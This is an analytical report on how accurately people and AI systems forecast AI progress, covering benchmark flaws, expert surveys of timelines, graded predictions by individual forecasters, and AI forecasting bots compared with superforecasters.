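Some forecasts are wrong because the benchmark is faulty. When Epoch AI analysed the 2025 survey, it thought 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had errors, too few to explain why scores stopped near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%.

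That would have made the survey's forecast of 88% almost impossible to reach. Models could still have reached it, because OpenAI also found that they had seen some of the problems during training and might remember the expected answer. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. The respondents may therefore have judged the models' ability correctly but been wrong about the test.

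FrontierMath also had errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that corrected 42% of the problems. The survey's forecast of 40% was very close to the reported 40.7%, but some of that match must be luck, because respondents could hardly have known how the errors would affect the score.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years of release, and that test problems have leaked into the training data of AI systems. A five-year forecast about a new benchmark may therefore resolve long after people have stopped using it. Resolution can also be delayed, as with Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a question about scores in June 2025 that was still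 unresolved that October, two months after its scheduled date.

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to how useful an AI system is. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives quick, clear feedback on separate problems, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. A forecaster could predict the RE-Bench score perfectly and still not know how much faster researchers will work with AI.

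Estimates of that speed-up vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study in which AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees estimated on average that AI made them about 4 times as fast. Because estimates of AI's current usefulness differ so much, forecasts of its usefulness in five years have no firm starting point.

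The 2025 survey also asked about several outcomes other than benchmark scores, and respondents underestimated some and overestimated others. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that starting from a more accurate $6.4 billion and tripling it, the top of the growth range that many respondents assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

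Respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' danger in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but respondents did much better at predicting benchmark scores.

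## AI timelines, expert surveys and individual forecasters

AI researchers now expect human-level AI about 19 years sooner than they did in 2016, but nobody can check those dates until it arrives or the dates pass. Individuals who made dated claims about AI were often right about the direction of progress and wrong about its timing. Only a few of these forecasts looked about five years ahead, and nobody has published the forecasters' intelligence test scores, so the forecasts don't show whether more intelligent people predict technology better.

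### The early polls

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several older polls and adds a new one. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 17% chose 20 years, which was far too soon. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

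Müller and Bostrom's survey ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked when it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50% date was later, at 2081, because a few people gave dates centuries away and nobody could give a date in the past.

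The headline date of 2040 depended a lot on who replied. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded, and 72 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, then a small specialism, that the researchers had organised or hosted. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group's median date was 2040, while the most cited authors' was 2050.

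Respondents to the same survey also chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% chose large datasets. Neural networks trained on large datasets have since produced nearly all the progress that people now argue about, and cognitive science has contributed much less.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

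AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to judge what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

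| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

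Müller and Bostrom noted that AI predictions tend to fall "in 25 years or so" whenever someone asks. The AI Impacts dates have not followed this pattern. Respondents' earlier date of 2061 would have put the event 37 years away in 2024, but by then they put it 18 years away.

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence can't know which way their next revision will go, because if they did, they would revise now. All three revisions in the table moved the date closer, which suggests that researchers were slow to take in what was happening. But three is a small sample, and the biggest revision came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

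One group of researchers instead came to expect human-level AI later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that included some people who had also answered in 2016. The year by which they collectively gave human-level AI a 50% probability moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance. They also moved their dates for several near-term milestones earlier, so seeing faster progress on particular tasks did not make them expect human-level AI sooner.

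### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations are made up of tasks, this date should be no later than the date for every task. In the latest survey it was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each respondent answered only a random selection of the questions, so the gap between the two dates doesn't mean that many contradicted themselves. But two random groups of researchers shouldn't differ by half a century unless the wording affects the answer. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires machines to be put to work, not just to be capable. Respondents may have read it that way, but the question was about what could be automated. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is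 so large.

The way a question is asked has a smaller effect on forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Some respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for a particular year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

Changing the wording from tasks to occupations therefore moves the date three times as much as eight years of AI progress did, so a single date such as 2042 deserves little weight. Changes between surveys are more informative, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all the questions stayed the same. The dates for both wordings moved earlier after 2022.

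A looser definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought such AI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but it suggests that these forecasts will be hard to score, because researchers disagree about whether such AI already exists.

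### Milestones that have come due

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists 32 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey, some of which can be checked. Respondents expected that by about 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school history essay that would earn a good grade. Language models could do that by early 2023. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90.

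Respondents were nearly right about the timing for poker. They expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, when robots were still far slower. They expected AI truck drivers by 2027, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

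These few examples fit the pattern in older records of predicted inventions, where forecasts about processing information did better than forecasts about physical machines. The information forecasts here were still wrong, though, because the milestones came earlier than predicted. Respondents seem to have noticed, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the expected dates of many milestones moved substantially earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents to the same survey gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027, which will soon be the first of the survey's long-range probabilities that can be checked. If 2027 passes without such machines, that will hardly count against a forecast of 10%.

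Metaculus users have changed their forecasts more than the researchers have, and in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that users' expected date for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even on a question that also requires skill with a robot. By July 2026, the forecast for that question on Metaculus's list had moved back to October 2032, while the forecast for a "weakly general" system that needs no robot was August 2028. Metaculus users update constantly, so their forecasts avoid the delay that affects surveys, but they have no more resolved forecasts of general AI to learn from than anyone else.

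### Scoring individual forecasters

For a fair comparison, every claim below earns one point if it came true by its date, half a point if it partly did, and nothing otherwise. This rule doesn't account for how hard the claims were, and Brier scores can't be calculated because none of these forecasters gave a probability for each claim.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later earned him a Nobel Prize, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

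By 2021 AI programs had matched radiologists in some tests of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms. No program could do the whole job, which includes choosing scans, combining the findings with a patient's history and advising other doctors. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original claim deserves no credit as a forecast, and although the narrower version might deserve half credit, he made it nine years later.

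Hinton knew more about deep learning than almost anyone, and he was right that it would improve rapidly. His forecast went wrong because he knew much less about hospitals. Predicting whether a technology will replace a profession requires knowledge of both the technology and the workplace.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay describing each year up to 2026 in as much realistic detail as he could. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its claims for the first three years. The totals in the table are sums of the yearly rows, because the published totals leave out two claims.

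| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

The score is lower for later years. With so few claims this could be chance, and the claims about later years may have been bolder, but a decline would also be expected if Kokotajlo's foresight weakened with distance. Most of the claims were easier to get right than they look today. Someone in 2021 who expected companies to keep building larger language models, and the public to notice, could have got many of them right from that alone.

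The essay's predictions for its last two years, 2025 and 2026, are the real test of forecasting five years ahead. It predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025. Meta's Cicero played about that well in late 2022, so Kokotajlo expected this too late. For 2026, the essay predicted AI assistants that act on their own as well as talk. These now exist and write a large share of some companies' software. It also predicted an internet split between rival political blocs, each with its own AI-driven censorship and propaganda. AI-written propaganda is real, but nothing that organised has appeared in the West. Kokotajlo has evaluated the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), though a forecaster is not the ideal judge of his own work.

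Overall, this is an impressive record for someone writing in 2021. He was better at predicting what AI systems would do than how they would affect politics. That matches the older finding that a technology's performance is easier to predict than its effects on society.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress becomes extremely fast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

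The scenario is faster than its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

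The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it later revised to "more like 75%". The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this would take about 35 months, until early 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until late 2027, a delay of roughly eight to twelve months. That is a good result if the pace stays constant, but the scenario depends on the pace increasing.

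Grading also led to arguments over what the scenario had predicted. One reader thought it predicted that AI would learn continually from experience by the end of 2025. The authors replied that the scenario places this in early 2027.

The group's dates for the decisive steps have moved repeatedly since then.

| When stated | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" | 2027 |
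| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, for the whole team | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, so the last change is bigger than the dates suggest. The dates moved later at the end of 2025 mainly because of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that this model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way.

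Newspapers treated that change as a retreat. *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, in The Independent, quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Less than a year later, the group moved its forecast back toward earlier dates. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes this mainly to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the estimate is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

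Changing one's mind is not a fault, and earlier evidence suggests that frequent updaters forecast better. But there is a limit to how much anyone should move. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and changes it only as far as each piece of news justifies. By the time the question resolves, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to:

p × (1 − p)

For an event that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and then up to 80% has made three changes of 0.3, and their squares add up to 0.27 even before the final move to 0% or 100%. This may be bad luck on one question, but a forecaster who does it on many questions is overreacting to news.

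Nobody has run this test on the AI Futures Project's dates. The blogger thezvi has the opposite complaint, that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting fast progress, had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would speed up as they did.

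### A company leader and a sceptic

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic's own figures are the most favourable test, because the company makes and sells AI for coding. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. That was eight months after the six-month deadline and two months after the twelve-month one, so neither prediction gets any credit.

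Yet the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In May 2026, a forecast of "no change" would have been wrong by nearly 80 percentage points, and a forecast of 100% by less than 20. Most people who laughed at Amodei's forecast would have done worse if they had given a number. He predicted the dates badly but the level well, at least for his own company.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known critic of such claims. He called the story told in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", as The Independent reported. In March 2024 he published seven predictions for the end of that year:

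- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4
- no massive advance, with GPT-5 either absent or disappointing
- price wars
- very little lasting advantage for any company
- no robust solution to AI's habit of making things up
- modest lasting use by businesses
- modest profits, shared among seven to ten firms

The first, third, fourth and fifth predictions came true. The second deserves half a point, since GPT-5 did not appear but OpenAI's reasoning models made a large advance in mathematics and coding late in the year. The sixth perhaps deserves another half, since business use was growing but still limited. The leading developers were mostly losing money, so the last gets half a point at best. The total is 5.5 out of 7, or 79%.

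| Forecaster | How far ahead | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton (2016) | 5 years | 1 | 0% |
| Kokotajlo (2021) | Up to about 3 years | 35 | 67% |
| Marcus (2024) | 10 months | 7 | 79% |
| Amodei (2025) | 3 to 12 months | 2 | 0% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the four forecasters. Several of Marcus's predictions were that something would not happen, which is usually the safe answer over ten months. He also forecast less than a third as far ahead as Kokotajlo did in his longest-range graded claim. Amodei made only two bold claims and Hinton only one. A harder test of Marcus is his still-open bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

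### Why a few people always look prescient

People learned Kokotajlo's name because the predictions in his essay turned out well. Suppose 1,000 people each publish a striking forecast that has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 will be right even if none has any special skill, and those 50 are the ones people will interview and remember.

Repeated success is much stronger evidence. If all 1,000 make a second forecast of the same kind, only two or three will be right both times by luck. After a third forecast, there is about a one in eight chance that anyone will have been right all three times by luck.

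Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 people are skilled and have a 50% chance of being right each time, while the other 990 have a 5% chance. After one round, about five skilled people and 50 lucky ones have been right, so a person with one success has a 9% chance of being skilled. That chance rises to 50% after two successes in a row and 91% after three.

The 35 claims in one essay count for a few successes at most, because most depend on the same view of language models and so aren't independent. *AI 2027* is more useful because readers knew in advance whose forecast they wanted to check. So far it has overestimated progress in 2025 and, if METR's estimate is right, somewhat underestimated the acceleration of research in 2026. This is a respectable second result for Kokotajlo, but it doesn't settle whether he is one of the ten.

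His advantage in 2021 may also have come from how few people were then asking where language models would lead in five years. Anyone who asked and extended the obvious trends could beat nearly everybody. Thousands of people now do this, so a forecaster with the same skill would stand out much less.

The best protection against remembering only the successful forecasts is to record everyone's predictions before the results are known. *2025 in AI predictions* does this for dated claims by many people, including plenty that failed. One social media user expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score in the list's assessment was 37.2%. Without the list, that forecast would have been forgotten, but it might have become famous if it had come true.

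### Whether insiders know better

Researchers at the leading companies expect faster change than others do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Similarly, Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the AI companies do.

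A survey can't separate the possible explanations for the difference in opinion between insiders and outsiders. Insiders may be better informed, since they use unreleased models and can see which experiments are working. Owning shares and needing to raise funding and attract customers may also influence their forecasts. And people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to take a job building it, so the difference could exist before they are hired.

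Insiders' reports about their own work have also been weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in February, which drew on a survey of how staff used its models, and found that the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier work showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR's November estimate, based on its own work inside the company, supported the claim that progress had accelerated. The insiders seem to have been right about the direction, at least, before most outsiders believed them.

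Such private knowledge probably helps for months rather than years, because companies release or announce most of what they have. It did not make Amodei's forecast accurate, even though the forecast covered a period short enough for inside information to matter. Kokotajlo wrote his best-known forecast as an outsider, before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it covered a time too distant for anyone to predict from unreleased models.

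Newer insider forecasts will provide a better test. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI capable of fully improving itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year he had earlier expected. He relies partly on a benchmark of research judgement on which AI's score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The benchmark has only eight tasks, compares AI with 24 human experts, and leaves out the choice of which problem to study. Less than a year of data is also a short record for projecting an exponential trend. But the forecast is public and dated, and Clark's information is as good as anyone's.

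These four people can't show whether intelligence improves forecasting. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Kokotajlo's reputation both suggest unusual ability, and their results point in opposite directions. But neither is a measure of intelligence, because Hinton won the prize for discoveries and Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from the forecast itself. None of the four has published an intelligence test score. Even with scores, a sample of four people chosen for their fame would be too small and too selective to detect a correlation of 0.22.

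## Whether more capable AI systems forecast better

More capable AI models generally make more accurate forecasts. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were probably about as good as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. Language models are also useful for testing the link between ability and accuracy, because they differ far more in ability than people who enter forecasting tournaments. But most questions used to test them are about politics, prices and current events, and very few of those scored so far had a horizon of even a year.

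### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions for ForecastBench, a test that Karger and colleagues started in 2024. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates with data such as share prices, interest rates and riot counts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers when the models forecast, so no model can have learned them in training.

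The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered entirely different ones. Raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. If the market gave an event an 80% chance and it did not happen, the market scores 0.64 on ForecastBench's 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.49, so the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, which is negative because the forecaster was less wrong than the market. The institute then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions so that the final figures look like ordinary Brier scores.

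For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's results. If models that usually do well all did badly on a question, it was probably hard. This method allows GPT-4.5 to be compared with the superforecasters through older models, even though the two had no questions in common.

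### Capability and accuracy across models

In the first round, Karger and colleagues compared 17 models' accuracy with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The correlation between rating and Brier score was −0.68, so higher-rated models tended to forecast better. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two models would be more accurate about 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the more intelligent of two people in the Good Judgment Project.

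The correlation between Brier score and the computing power used in training was −0.67, though it is based on fewer models and is barely statistically significant. On Karger and colleagues' trend line, the Brier score falls by about 0.028 with each tenfold increase in computing power. They projected that models trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations would match superforecasters, but the top of their 95% range was almost 900 times the bottom.

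Ability may predict accuracy better among models than among people partly because the models varied so much, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model also answered hundreds of questions, so luck affected its score less. But a more capable model has usually been trained on more text, and more recent text, so its advantage could come from knowledge as much as from reasoning. Researchers studying people could measure knowledge separately with quizzes.

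AI systems also do much more work on a question than people can. Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. Among people, time spent on a question predicted accuracy better than intelligence did, so some of the AI systems' success may come from the amount of work they do rather than from intelligence.

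In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which tests major models with a standard prompt and runs tournaments for forecasting bots built by outside developers. In its first four quarterly tournaments, the choice of model made the biggest difference to how well bots did. Bots that simply asked one of the newest and most capable models for a forecast finished in the top five.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that 34 of the 39 developers who responded were using frontier models by autumn 2025, and that the tools and instructions around the model then mattered much more than the model itself. The five best bots with added tools and instructions beat versions without them by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the gain from good tools was equal to roughly nine months of model progress. Among the prize-winners,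 86% averaged several forecasts, but the survey included only ten developers who hadn't won prizes, so it is weak evidence about which additions work.

### From trailing superforecasters to likely parity

| Reported | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (unadjusted) | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| January 2026 | 0.085 | 0.102 (early Grok 4.20, tied with Cassi AI) |

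In October 2025, superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of someone who always answers 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The general public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when it was behind only the superforecasters.

The best systems in January used very different methods. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that xAI gave Grok the question and a web search, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI's more elaborate system also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if the two differed a lot. This check improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

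In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Cassi AI's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

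Bots also rose quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Metaculus's own bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AIs came first, second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, yet it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that most of its forecasting ability came from the underlying language models, which anyone can use.

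The cup is weaker evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up. The spring contest had only about fifty questions, so luck had a large effect. If half of the strong entrants were bots no better than the humans, bots would still take at least three of the top five places half the time. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

### Whether the comparison is fair

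Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone, with little chance to update. The second objection is only partly right. Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which the 39 superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through. The human score is also the median of about eight people's answers per question, so it already benefits from combining forecasts. But the superforecasters couldn't keep revising their forecasts over several months, as they did in the Good Judgment Project, and they may do better now that AI can help with their research.

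The comparison also depends on the difficulty adjustment because the human forecasts are old. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, in which people and current systems could answer the same questions.

Another complaint is that the models can see market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts were exact copies. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well copying the prices would score. The table uses the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50%.

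| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5% |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1% |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6% |

Copying the market price therefore can't explain Cassi AI's result, because even the newer price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3%. The superforecasters also saw market prices, so the models had no special advantage. But of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. On these questions, the best AI and the best people are about equal, and both are perhaps slightly better than the market. Few five-year technology questions have a busy market to start from, so the low score without prices is worrying,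 although the models in that test had only basic instructions.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but did not beat it. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a little over 90%. This evidence is useful but covers only one subject, and the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, most of which markets predict well.

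That test was a backtest, in which the AI forecast events that had already happened. Backtests can leak the answers, because developers don't always know exactly when a model's training data end, and a web search may return articles written later. In 2024 Phan and colleagues claimed that their system had beaten a human crowd on 177 resolved questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952, but the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Leaks are a good reason to distrust claims based on backtests, but they don't affect ForecastBench or the Metaculus Cup, which use unresolved questions. In the *Financial Times* test, a leak would have helped the AI, so it can't explain why the AI failed to beat the market.

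The best evidence that AI had not matched professional forecasters used to be Metaculus's contests between teams of bots and teams of professionals. In the four quarters ending in June 2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where 0 is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did. In the last contest, ten professionals answered 96 questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that bots couldn't copy them. The gap seems to have widened over the year, but the margins of error were about ten points either way, so the widening could be chance.

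One surprise can matter a lot in contests of this size. Metaculus gives the example of whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals gave this a 78% chance, because he had gone in the previous two years and was close to Donald Trump. The bots gave it 20%. He did not attend, so on the 0-to-2 scale the professionals' Brier score was 1.22 and the bots' was 0.08.

The professionals' lead has since almost disappeared. They were still slightly ahead in spring 2026, when ten of them answered 99 of the tournament's 297 questions, according to Metaculus. In Wilson's summer 2026 results, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26. Choosing bots by their final ranking favours lucky ones, but these contests avoid the main weakness of ForecastBench because they gave people and machines the same questions at the same time, and their results are much the same as ForecastBench's.

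### Who predicted parity

Parity between AI and top human forecasters is itself a technological advance that people have tried to predict. Bastani and colleagues report that in a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores, an improvement of about 0.016 a year, and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

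If the institute's July report is right, the trend line's projected date was about four months too late, Cowen was roughly right, and Silver was wrong by at least nine years. Silver could still be right if AI has to beat a well-organised team that updates its forecasts for months, but the summer contest against professionals suggests that AI may soon do that too.

Other forecasts from early 2026 also look too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, came closest, as one would expect if forecasting skill carries over to technology. But all three medians were later than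 the date implied by the trend line the institute had already published. The superforecasters could still be right, because the question requires AI to beat their score and so far it has probably only matched it.

Some superforecasters had also warned that an early AI win would mean little, because with so many AI entries, one might win by luck. In February 2026, Metaculus projected from its own trend line that AI would be ahead of its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Extending the trend worked well here, as it does for the cost of established products, but this was only one forecast over about a year.

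### Thirty technology ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI systems to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products before they are made. All of them read the same anonymous 500-word summaries while the outcomes were still unknown.

Nineteen language models each made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order. The researchers combined the answers of 346 managers, who compared three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without using the internet.

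| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper also gives the best investor's share of correct pairs as roughly 60%, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

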